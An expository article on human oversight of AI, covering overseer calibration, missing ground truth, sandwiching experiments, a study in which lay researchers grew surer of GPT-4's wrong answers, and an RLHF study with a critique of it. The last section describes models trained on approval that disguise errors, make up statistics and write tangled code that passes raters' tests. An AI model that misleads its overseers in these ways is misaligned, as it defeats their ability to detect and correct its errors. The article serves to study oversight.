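# Human overseers of AI and their awareness of what they cannot check

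## What it means for an overseer to know the limits of a check

Radiologists oversee AI when they review scans that software has flagged, and so do the people AI developers pay to compare a chatbot's answers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, a set criterion or the law requires it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight from control. Control aims to prevent failures before or while a system runs, whereas oversight mostly finds and corrects them, so it depends on being able to detect them.

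An overseer is a person or organisation that decides whether to accept an AI system's output or behaviour. An overseer who knows they cannot check an output can ask for help or refuse to approve it. If they wrongly believe they can check it, they will do neither, and they will give nobody else a reason to check it.

People are asked to judge work they could not have done themselves mostly because judging is often easier than doing. For example, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) notes that confirming a bug in a program takes less skill than finding it. Chatbot training relies on this difference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and the training pushes the model towards outputs that people rate highly, including any flaws the raters do not see. There may also be nobody better to ask. *On the Quest for Effectiveness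 in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that organisations adopt AI systems in the hope of better decisions than their experts make, and the same experts then end up supervising the system. But judging is not always easier. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, lists the premise that it is easier among the assumptions whose failure would undermine the supervision of very capable models. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, held that typical people could already no longer consistently evaluate language models' output without help. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let a weaker judge reliably supervise a more capable system.

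### Four situations

Suppose a programmer has to approve login code that an AI system wrote. She may check it herself by reading the logic and confirming that the page rejects some wrong passwords. She may come to an encryption routine that she knows she cannot judge, and send it to a specialist. She may instead mark the routine as checked because it passes the tests that came with the code, although the same AI wrote those tests and they cover only the cases in which the routine works. Or she may complete every check on her list without knowing that one is missing, because she has never heard that the time a program takes to compare two passwords can reveal the password. A comparison that stops at the first wrong character runs slightly longer for each character an attacker gets right, so an attacker with a precise clock can work out the password one character at a time.

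The programmer who trusted the worthless tests and the one who did not know about timing each had an unrecognised gap, something an overseer cannot check and does not realise they cannot check. The two gaps need different remedies. The first programmer asked the right question but relied on bad evidence, and a colleague who asks where the tests came from may be enough to make her doubt her answer. The second did not know to ask about timing, so asking how sure she is about it would itself tell her what she had missed. If asked only how sure she is about the code as a whole, she would answer honestly, but her answer would not reveal the gap.

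More reviewers may not catch what the first one missed. Manheim and Homewood observe that human reviewers miss mistakes either because they are fallible or because they lack the understanding needed to catch a given type of failure. They note that further review makes up only for fallibility. If ten programmers have never heard of timing attacks, all ten are likely to approve code that is vulnerable to one.

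A check can also fail before the overseer judges anything. Gaube and colleagues follow Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, in treating monitoring as signal detection, the problem of picking a signal out of noise. The relevant cues must reach the overseer, who must then notice them and read them correctly. The overseer seems least able to notice a cue that never reached him. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined what the makers of 24 AI research systems had published. They found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A reader who finds the code sensible could easily think he has checked the result.

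The paperwork looks the same in all four situations because a human reviewed the code in each. Manheim and Homewood therefore do not count a person in the loop as proof of meaningful supervision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise calls human involvement "effective" only when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

### Measuring verdicts and the confidence behind them

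Telling the situations apart takes a ground truth: the correct answer, which someone has established independently of the overseer's verdict. Given one, the simplest measure is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that an overseer accepts as correct. (Researchers who treat the error as the thing to find call the same mistake a miss.)

The other measures concern confidence. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that prove right. In the example that Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, give, someone who reports 75% confidence over many questions is well calibrated if 75% of the answers turn out to be correct. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right verdicts from their wrong ones. (Metacognition is the monitoring and regulation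 of one's own thinking.)

*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes the usual way to measure sensitivity. The method treats each level of the confidence scale in turn as the cut-off between "high" and "low" confidence. For each cut-off, it plots the share of right verdicts given with high confidence against the share of wrong verdicts given with high confidence. The area under the resulting curve (AUC) is the measure of sensitivity. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn right verdict came with more confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every right verdict came with more confidence than any wrong one.

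People usually score between chance (an AUC of 0.5) and perfect (1). In an experiment on learners and AI assistants, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.75 for people who had no AI and 0.70 for people who had an AI and no further help; the conditions did not differ significantly. Calculating an AUC requires both right and wrong answers from the same person, and 64 of the 146 people without AI gave only one kind, so they have no score. Nor can an AUC be calculated for an overseer whose mistakes are never discovered.

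A person's confidence can be poorly calibrated yet perfectly sensitive to whether she is right. Fleming and Lau imagine someone who answers 60% of a set of questions correctly, and who gives every correct answer 90% confidence and every error 80%. She is badly overconfident, but anyone who learnt how she uses the scale could rely on her 90s and discard her 80s. Poor sensitivity is harder to fix. Li and Steyvers (2025) note in *Beyond Accuracy* that rescaling an AI model's confidence scores after the fact can often fix calibration, while improving sensitivity typically requires changing the model or its training. Rescaling wouldn't improve a person's sensitivity either, because moving every rating up or down leaves their order unchanged.

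Sensitivity also depends on skill at the task itself. Fleming and Lau describe the extreme case of someone who performs at chance, whose correct answers are all flukes that introspection cannot identify. So an overseer who cannot tell good outputs from bad ones also cannot tell which of their own verdicts are right, though they may still know that they are guessing. Asking them once how good their checks are will not show whether they know this. Fleming and Lau point out that a single self-rating mixes a general tendency to rate oneself high or low with real blindness to one's own performance, and that separating the two requires a confidence rating for each verdict.

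Overseers confidently accept wrong outputs partly because of familiar biases. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little attention to evidence against it. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act warns of this danger, yet the Act's oversight requirement assumes that people are able to oversee AI. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Making people look harder should reduce automation bias, but it also gives them more chances to find support for what they already believe, and non-experts who research an AI's wrong answer can end up surer of it. Steyvers and Peters add that people without expertise in a topic are worse at judging how much others know about it, and may go by surface features such as an answer's length or lack of hedging.

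### A better model and the same overseer

An overseer can have a reassuring record and still miss most of an AI system's errors. In an invented example, a system produces 100 outputs, of which 80 are correct. The overseer accepts 75 of the correct outputs and 15 of the 20 wrong ones, and reports 90% confidence in every verdict. With 75 correct acceptances and 5 correct rejections, the overseer's accuracy is 80%, but the false positive rate is 75%, because 15 of the 20 wrong outputs were accepted. The overseer is also overconfident, since 90% confidence exceeds 80% accuracy, and an audit against the right answers would reveal this.

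Now the developer releases a better model, which is right 95 times in 100. The overseer is no better at checking, and accepts the same share of right outputs and the same share of wrong outputs as before.

| | Model right 80 times in 100 | Model right 95 times in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 75 of 80 | about 89 of 95 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 15 of 20 | 3.75 of 5 on average |
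| False positive rate | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy of verdicts | 80% | about 90% |
| Stated confidence | 90% | 90% |
| AUC of confidence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy if the overseer accepted everything | 80% | 95% |

The overseer now looks almost perfectly calibrated but still misses three quarters of the errors. They correctly judge 93.75% of correct outputs and 25% of incorrect ones, so if p is the share of outputs that are correct, their accuracy is 0.9375p + 0.25(1 − p), or 0.25 + 0.6875p. Each point of improvement in the model adds about 0.7 points to the overseer's accuracy. On a batch of hard questions where the model is right half the time, the overseer's accuracy drops to 59% while their confidence stays at 90%. An overseer's calibration therefore depends on the model and the material too.

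In the bottom row of the table, the overseer does no better with the first model than someone who approves every output. With the second model the overseer does worse than that, because about six of the seven outputs they reject are correct.

The Brier score, a more sophisticated measure, does not solve the problem. Fleming and Lau describe it as the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Here it falls from 0.17 to about 0.09. The score equals the unpredictability of the outcomes plus the calibration error, minus resolution, which measures how far accuracy differs between confidence levels. Most of the fall comes from outcomes becoming more predictable, and the rest from the calibration error shrinking to almost nothing. Resolution is zero both times because this overseer only ever uses one confidence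 level.

An overseer who is equally confident in every output gives the organisation no way to decide which ones to recheck. Suppose the organisation can recheck only ten of the 90 outputs that the overseer accepted from the first model. It must choose them at random, and will find fewer than two of the 15 errors on average. If the overseer were less confident about the doubtful outputs, the organisation could recheck those first. Li and Steyvers make the corresponding point about AI advice, that a system's overall accuracy is a broad guide but users cannot tell from it which individual answers to trust. An overseer who reports 90% confidence every time may be relying on little more than the model's reputation.

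Being calibrated on average does not show that an overseer knows the limits of their checks. A low AUC does not by itself show that they lack this knowledge, because someone who judges each output by tossing a coin and reports 50% confidence in each verdict is calibrated, has an AUC of 0.5 and knows that every verdict is a guess. Lower confidence on the outputs an overseer cannot check would be evidence that they know their limits.

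If anything, holding the acceptance rates constant overstates how well the overseer catches errors, because people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it becomes rarer. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and non-cancerous ones, with labels from three specialists as the ground truth. When only one image in ten showed a blast cell, the average student missed 51.1% of the blast cells, despite knowing the proportion in advance. Whether reviewers of AI output behave as these students did is an empirical question, but the errors they look for also become rarer as a model improves.

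When one cell in ten was a blast cell, the majority verdict of seven students missed more blast cells than a single student did. Epping and colleagues explain this with a simple case. If each of three judges is right with probability p, independently of the others, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. Three copies of the overseer in the example, each catching a quarter of the errors, would catch only about 16% by majority vote. Their overall accuracy on the better model would still rise to about 95%, because the vote also cancels most of the mistaken rejections.

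### The missing ground truth

All of these calculations depend on knowing which outputs were wrong, and the overseer in the example does not know this. The overseer's record of the first 100 outputs contains only 90 acceptances and 10 rejections. An overseer who perfectly judged 90 correct outputs and 10 wrong ones would leave the same record, but with a false positive rate of zero instead of 75%. The central difficulty is that an overseer without ground truth has no direct measure of what they missed.

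Overseers do not reliably learn from experience which errors they miss. A rejected output usually gets a second look because somebody has to redo it, but an accepted one gets a second look only if it causes visible trouble. Manheim and Homewood warn that people may discover errors only after a long delay and that feedback sometimes masks them, as in predictive policing, where patrols record crime in the places the software sends them, which makes its predictions seem correct. Where no better metric exists, they suggest a rough one that multiplies the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. An organisation can count from its own logs how many outputs people reviewed and how many known faults they fixed, but it cannot calculate the detection rate from those logs alone, because that requires the total number of faults, including those nobody found.

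Sometimes people also disagree about what the ground truth is. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring system that invites three of ten female candidates and four of ten male candidates. This signals unfairness by the system supplier's standard, but it is unclear whether that standard binds the employer's overseer. Until someone decides, it is hard to say whether an overseer who let the result stand gave in to automation bias or exercised judgement.

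A few fields have a ready way to establish the correct answer. In formal mathematics, a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof mechanically, can decide whether an AI's proof is valid, and Ding and colleagues count such work among the clearest cases of AI research that others can audit. Elsewhere, an organisation has to create cases with known answers, for instance by planting faults, or get the answers from people who know more. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposes experiments that take the second approach, using tasks at which human specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current AI systems fail. The non-specialists act as the overseer, and the specialists supply the answers. In the paper's first trial, on two sets of test questions, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better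 than the assistant alone and than they themselves did unaided. The experimenters could measure this improvement because they had the answers. There may be no such specialists for the tasks that motivate the research, since people by definition struggle to evaluate tasks that need scalable oversight, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes.

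## Non-experts who researched an AI's wrong answers and grew more confident in them

In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design in which non-specialists oversee a model and specialists supply the answers. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* tried a simplified version in 2022, with an answer key in place of the specialists. People chatted with an assistant built by Anthropic and answered two sets of four-option questions. One set came from school, university and professional exams. The other covered short stories of about 5,000 words. People would have needed 15 to 30 minutes to read a story but had only five.

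| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of people alone | 57% | 49% |
| Accuracy of the model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Accuracy of the model, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| Accuracy of people with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Confidence of people alone | 54% | 38% |
| Confidence of people with the model | 80% | 75% |

The trial was small, with only four people's answers counted for each set, because the experimenters excluded a fifth person in each group who had beaten the model unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which of their methods worked. The paper concedes that this removes one of the main difficulties of overseeing a capable model. Even so, using the model made people slightly overconfident on the exam questions, where they had been slightly underconfident without it. When the four participants'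 combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

The participants described some careful methods, such as restarting the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts and found reason to doubt that these methods explained the result. On the exam questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people who ended up with a wrong one. Participants did best on questions where they sent no messages. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

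Longer conversations should have gone better if cross-examination had been producing the right answers, but they did not. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may instead have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest. The evidence is indirect, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, whatever strategy people follow.

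A rough calculation shows that the strategy could explain their scores. Suppose people knew 43% of the exam answers and guessed at random on the other 57%. They would score about 57% alone, which matches their actual score. If they instead accepted the model's answers on the questions they didn't know, and 57% of those answers were right, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%, which matches their actual score with the model. They could therefore have reached that score without being able to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The match does not prove that people worked this way, and the calculation assumes that the model does equally well on the questions people know and the ones they don't.

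People who follow this strategy know something about their limits, since they know which questions they can answer themselves, but their false positive rate on all the others is 100%.

The strategy also helps less as models improve. If people know a share k of the answers and the model is right on a share m of the questions, together they are right on a share k + (1 − k)m, which is k(1 − m) more than the model alone. With k at 0.43, the gain is 18 percentage points when the model is right 57% of the time, but only 2 points when it is right 95% of the time. Even those 2 points depend on the model still making mistakes that a layperson can correct. The gain is even smaller on harder questions, because people know fewer of the answers.

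On the story questions, right and wrong answers both took about 4.5 messages. Recchia and colleagues point out that participants could hardly have answered from their own knowledge, since the questions were about fiction that nobody had time to finish. But participants had the text, and some checked the model in a way that takes no expertise, by asking it for a quotation that contained the answer and then looking for the quotation in the story.

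### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia and colleagues wanted questions that laypeople would know little about. The longer version of their paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes a preliminary experiment in which 192 people each chatted with GPT-3.5 about four two-option questions. They were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% if they had accepted the answers the model gave when asked directly.

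In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant had gotten contradictory statements from the model, pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning, or both. Errors would be much harder to detect this way if the model were consistently wrong.

The main experiment gave people more time, better pay and access to the internet. The 106 participants, all freelancers in the United Kingdom, worked through 48 two-option questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. Experts wrote or checked the questions, and the experimenters reworded those on law and surgery so that nobody could find the answer by pasting the question into a search engine. GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 correctly.

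For each question, participants first moved a slider to show how likely they thought each option was. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing only that its answers were right most of the time, and moved the slider again. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI, they set the slider a final time. A random half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

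The other half were in a baseline condition called open consultancy, in which the judge sees the answer the AI chose and its argument for that answer. In ordinary consultancy, experimenters make the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it scores 50%. In open consultancy, a judge who always agrees scores as well as the AI does, which was 75% here. This makes open consultancy harder to beat and closer to everyday use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. Debate between AI systems has beaten ordinary consultancy in several experiments, but Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model.

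The AI-written research questions did not help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). Both groups would have done about as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers without doing any research. Two other measures chosen in advance, based on the probability participants gave to the correct answer, also showed no significant difference.

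In the first wave of 67 people, the group with research questions did worse on all three measures, including accuracy (72% right against 74%). The difference disappeared in the second wave of 39 people. Before that wave, the experimenters added a $15 bonus for each right answer and dropped an instruction to spend leftover time verifying claims in the AI's answer. Either change might have mattered, or the second wave may have been too small to show the effect.

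The research questions were of middling quality, perhaps because the model that wrote them had also produced the answers. For the 12 answers that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction. Every set of six contained at least one helpful question, but participants had little information to help them identify it. Even among the questions GPT-4 had labelled high priority, the experts approved of only 55%.

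Ten more people, who were not part of the randomised comparison, did the task without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing GPT-4's answers lowered the best researchers' scores. Still, scores should vary less among people who see an AI's answers if they mostly end up agreeing with them.

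### Surer of the wrong answer

Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it, which was reasonable, since they knew the model was usually right. Recchia and colleagues report that participants' confidence rose again, on average, while they researched the answer, whether it was right or wrong. Useful research should have raised their confidence when the answer was right and lowered it when the answer was wrong.

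Participants' confidence rose less when GPT-4's answer was wrong. By the end of their research, they had raised the odds on wrong answers by a factor about half as large as for right ones. For someone who started at 50%, that could mean finishing at 80% on a right answer and 66% on a wrong one. Their confidence therefore carried some information about which answers were wrong, but someone who is 66% sure of a wrong answer still accepts it.

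An average over all the questions would hide the problem. The odds that participants gave to the correct answer roughly doubled during the research, but the model was right three times in four, so their confidence in the correct answer would have risen on average even if they had grown surer of the model's answer on every question.

The research questions from GPT-4 did not correct this. Participants who received them moved as far towards its wrong answers as the other group did, and less far towards its right answers.

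In their written explanations, participants often said they became more confident in the AI's answer when they found nothing that specifically contradicted it. One person, who had used all of the research questions and become more confident in a wrong answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Another had read about the exceptions to the rule against hearsay, which generally keeps second-hand statements out of court. This participant decided that the evidence met several exceptions and saw no reason to favour the other option.

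Unlike the other two, a third participant admitted that the research had not brought them close to an answer. They leaned towards the AI because it is right more often than not, but they had known that before they started, so it was no reason to be more confident afterwards.

### When finding nothing is evidence

Failing to find an objection to an answer is good evidence for it only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. Suppose 75% of an AI's answers are right, and a search never turns up a convincing objection to a right answer but exposes a wrong one with probability d. Out of 100 answers, the search leaves 75 right ones and 25(1 − d) wrong ones unchallenged. By Bayes' rule, an unchallenged answer is right with probability 75 / (75 + 25(1 − d)).

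| Chance that the search exposes a wrong answer (d) | Chance that an unchallenged answer is right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 94% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 0% | 75% |

Looking up a word in a dictionary is often a search with a high d. One of the Lojban questions asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed by a single word, which GPT-4 translated as "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. If it had mixed them up, a Lojban dictionary would probably have revealed the mistake. The hearsay question is harder to check by searching. A layperson can find a description of each exception whether or not the exception applies, and may miss the condition that rules it out.

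The overseer has to estimate d, the chance that a search will turn up a refutation if the answer is wrong. This is hard for non-experts, because it takes some knowledge of a subject to know what a refutation would look like. If the AI is right 75% of the time, an overseer who thinks d is 80% when it is really 10% will be 94% confident after a search that finds nothing, but the answer will be right only 77% of the time. The research also makes this overconfidence harder to recognise, since the overseer can now point to 20 minutes of checking. Practice questions with known answers would give overseers at least a rough idea of how many wrong answers their searches miss.

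Even a perfect reasoner should become surer of a wrong answer after an unlucky search, but this does not explain a rise in average confidence. When d is 10%, a perfect reasoner's confidence drops to zero for a tenth of the wrong answers and rises to 77% for the rest, so their average confidence in the wrong answers falls from 75% to 69%. More generally, someone who judges the strength of the evidence correctly cannot expect to become surer of wrong answers on average. The experiment had only 12 wrong answers, so chance could have played some part, but participants more likely overrated their searches or misread what they found.

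Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in participants' confidence in the wrong answers to confirmation bias. Another possibility is that the internet was misleading on these questions. GPT-4 may have got some of them wrong because the most accessible sources favour the wrong option. If so, people who never saw its answer might also have moved towards that option. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites earlier research in which people with lower digital literacy were more likely to come across unreliable search results and accept them. To separate the two explanations, the experimenters would have needed a large, randomly chosen group to research the questions without seeing GPT-4's answer.

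### Experts and newer models

Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may not apply to expert judges or to stronger oversight methods such as debate. They also tested only two-option questions, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

More recent work suggests that the underlying behaviour persists. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that looking things up online was among the most common ways people checked a chatbot's answers, but that they did so inconsistently. They may also fail to pick the right answers to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw no indication of the AI's uncertainty checked its wrong answers no more than its right ones.

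*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined questions on which an AI model had low confidence, where human judgement ought to be most useful. People who saw the model's top two answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

Wrong advice can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who received wrong advice replaced "I don't know" with answers that were more often incorrect, and reported higher confidence. Paying people for accuracy partly corrected this. Payment helped less in Recchia and colleagues' second wave, where participants' confidence in wrong answers still rose during their research despite the $15 bonus.

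Expertise seems to protect people only partly from an AI's wrong answers. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, notes that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check.

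Experts can also underuse a good model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, whose median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with a language model and 74% without one. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who did not have it. Training may narrow this gap. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites newer work in which physicians seem to benefit more from a model if they are also trained to use AI. None of these figures measures whether doing research makes experts more confident in an AI's wrong answers. The effect would probably be smaller for experts, because they know better what a refutation would look like.

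The effect could be larger with a model trained to persuade its judges. Fabien Roger introduced the term open consultancy in 2024 for a test in which developers reward the AI according to how likely the judge thinks its answer is to be correct, so that it learns to produce answers and arguments that judges believe. Recchia and colleagues used GPT-4 without this training, and agree that Roger's version would be a harder test.

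## Raters of a model trained on human approval, and the dispute over that experiment

RLHF could make a model more persuasive without anyone intending it, because raters approve of some outputs that are wrong.

### Looking right and being right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes between correctness, approval and reward. An output is correct if it is what the developer actually wants, such as a program without bugs. It has approval if a rater, who usually has limited time, accepts it. Reward is the score that training increases. It normally comes from a reward model, which imitates human ratings, because having people rate every output would be too expensive. So training raises approval only as far as the reward model matches the raters' judgments, and it raises correctness only as far as those judgments are accurate.

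Sometimes a model exploits a flaw in the reward that human raters do not share. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising system that scored well on an automatic measure with barely readable text, which any rater would reject. A flaw that the reward model inherits from the raters is harder to notice, because reward and approval then rise together. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites research in which raters and reward models both favoured lists, bold text and emojis, and in which much of the measured gain from training on preferences came from longer responses. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a robotic hand meant to grasp an object. The raters saw only flat images, and the hand learnt to block their view of the object, which looked to them like grasping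 it.

In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong. Raters accept every right answer, 10% of the 20 wrong answers with obvious errors, and 90% of the 20 with subtle errors. Training then eliminates the obvious errors, either by correcting them or by replacing them with subtle ones.

| | Before training | Obvious errors corrected | Obvious errors disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
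| Right answers | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Answers approved | 80 | 98 | 96 |
| Wrong answers approved | 20 | 18 | 36 |
| False positive rate | 50% | 90% | 90% |

A developer who only counts approvals would see 98 or 96 and could barely tell the two outcomes apart, although one model makes twice as many errors as the other. The false positive rate doesn't separate them either, since it rises to 90% in both cases. A developer can distinguish them by comparing the rate before and after training on only the questions that the model got wrong both times, as Wen and colleagues did. If training corrected the obvious errors, only the 20 subtle ones remain in this group, and raters accepted 90% of those both before and after training. If training disguised the errors, all 40 remain, and the false positive rate on them rises from 50% to 90%.

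The result of training a model on human approval probably depends on whether the model can more easily learn to give correct answers or answers that only look correct. The same would be true of AI-written research if developers trained models on reviewers' approval.

### Before and after training

Wen and colleagues presented their paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, as the first systematic study of whether standard RLHF unintentionally misleads human raters. They trained two small models of about seven billion parameters each. One answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Three to five people with no time limit determined the ground truth for the questions, and an average of 34 tests per problem determined it for the programs.

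The experimenters trained the question-answering model against two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' responses. The experimenters had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose two because raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This rule matched raters' verdicts almost as well as raters matched each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63).

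Thirty-five people then judged the answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. The experimenters had tried out more people and dropped those who were careless or blindly agreed with the model. None of the raters knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

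| | Questions, reward from verdicts on arguments | Questions, reward from general preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In one of them, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected from tossing a coin.

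The raters put at least as much effort into evaluating the model's output after it was trained. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version (558 seconds against 540). Nine of the ten programming raters made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, but with so few people the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

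### What the raters' confidence was worth

Raters also stated how confident they were. On the questions, they marked more wrong answers as right with 100% confidence after the model's training. On the programs, the increase was mainly in wrong programs marked correct with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest that the programming raters knew the problems were hard and so hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

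Wen and colleagues warn against treating these figures as probabilities, because they designed the payments to discourage raters from answering "unsure". A programming rater earned $9 for a right verdict given with 100% confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence, the payments were $4 and $2. Claiming certainty therefore paid more on average than claiming 75% whenever the verdict had more than a one in six chance of being right. A pure guess earned an average of $5 at 100% confidence, compared with $3 at 75% and $2 for "unsure". Raters who wanted the most money would always claim certainty, so the many who chose 75% gave up money by admitting doubt. On the questions, a right verdict earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50, so raters lost nothing by overstating their confidence.

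The payments were the same for both versions of the model, so they cannot by themselves explain why the raters' confidence in wrong outputs changed. But the payments make it impossible to calculate the raters' calibration from the confidence they reported.

### Errors that pass the raters' own tests

Before RLHF, wrong programs typically failed the first test that a rater wrote. After RLHF, some passed all three to five of the rater's tests. One of these passed 26.8% of the full set of tests for its problem. Before RLHF, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it was laid out clearly enough for raters to find the mistake. The wrong programs written after RLHF had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on testing. These programs also contained fewer of the errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

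These raters were much like the programmer who trusted the tests that came with an AI's code, but they had written their own tests. They could have learnt that their tests were weak by running them on programs with known bugs.

When answering the questions, the untrained model sometimes started out defending one option and ended up defending the other. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. One rater accepted a wrong answer because the model's "statement and statistics" supported it, but the model had made up the statistics. The trained model also picked genuine quotations that seemed to support the wrong option, so a rater could not expose the error by searching for the quotations in the passage.

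As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness. The models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, but does not show whether a typical developer's reward would have the same flaws.

### Training without the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that the rewards were not typical. They had planned to build on the experiment, and began by reproducing the question-answering training with the general reward model. As in the original, the reward rose while accuracy slipped. They then found that about 98% of a trained model's answers were the same letter, which was A in some runs and B in others. The model that Wen and colleagues had released as their starting point already chose B 88.5% of the time,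 which they had not known. Anyone could have found this by counting the answers, without reading the passages.

Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to the code, which cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) to 482. They used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to answer each question. It classified the text as insufficient for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. These classifications could be wrong, but GPT-4o chose the right answer more than 90% of the time when given the full passage.

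The reward model received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, not the passage. The model usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it. Training therefore had almost no way to correct errors, and disguising them was the main way left to raise the reward.

Chandna and colleagues then ran the training with the full passage available to both models. To fit it, they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and revised the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

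To isolate the effect of the missing text, they cut the passages again and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the improvement depended on the full passages. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even though the passages were as short as in the original experiment. This is hard to reconcile with their summary, which attributes the original effect entirely to the missing text. Either the newer model or the new instructions must also have made a difference, and they did not have the computing budget to find out which.

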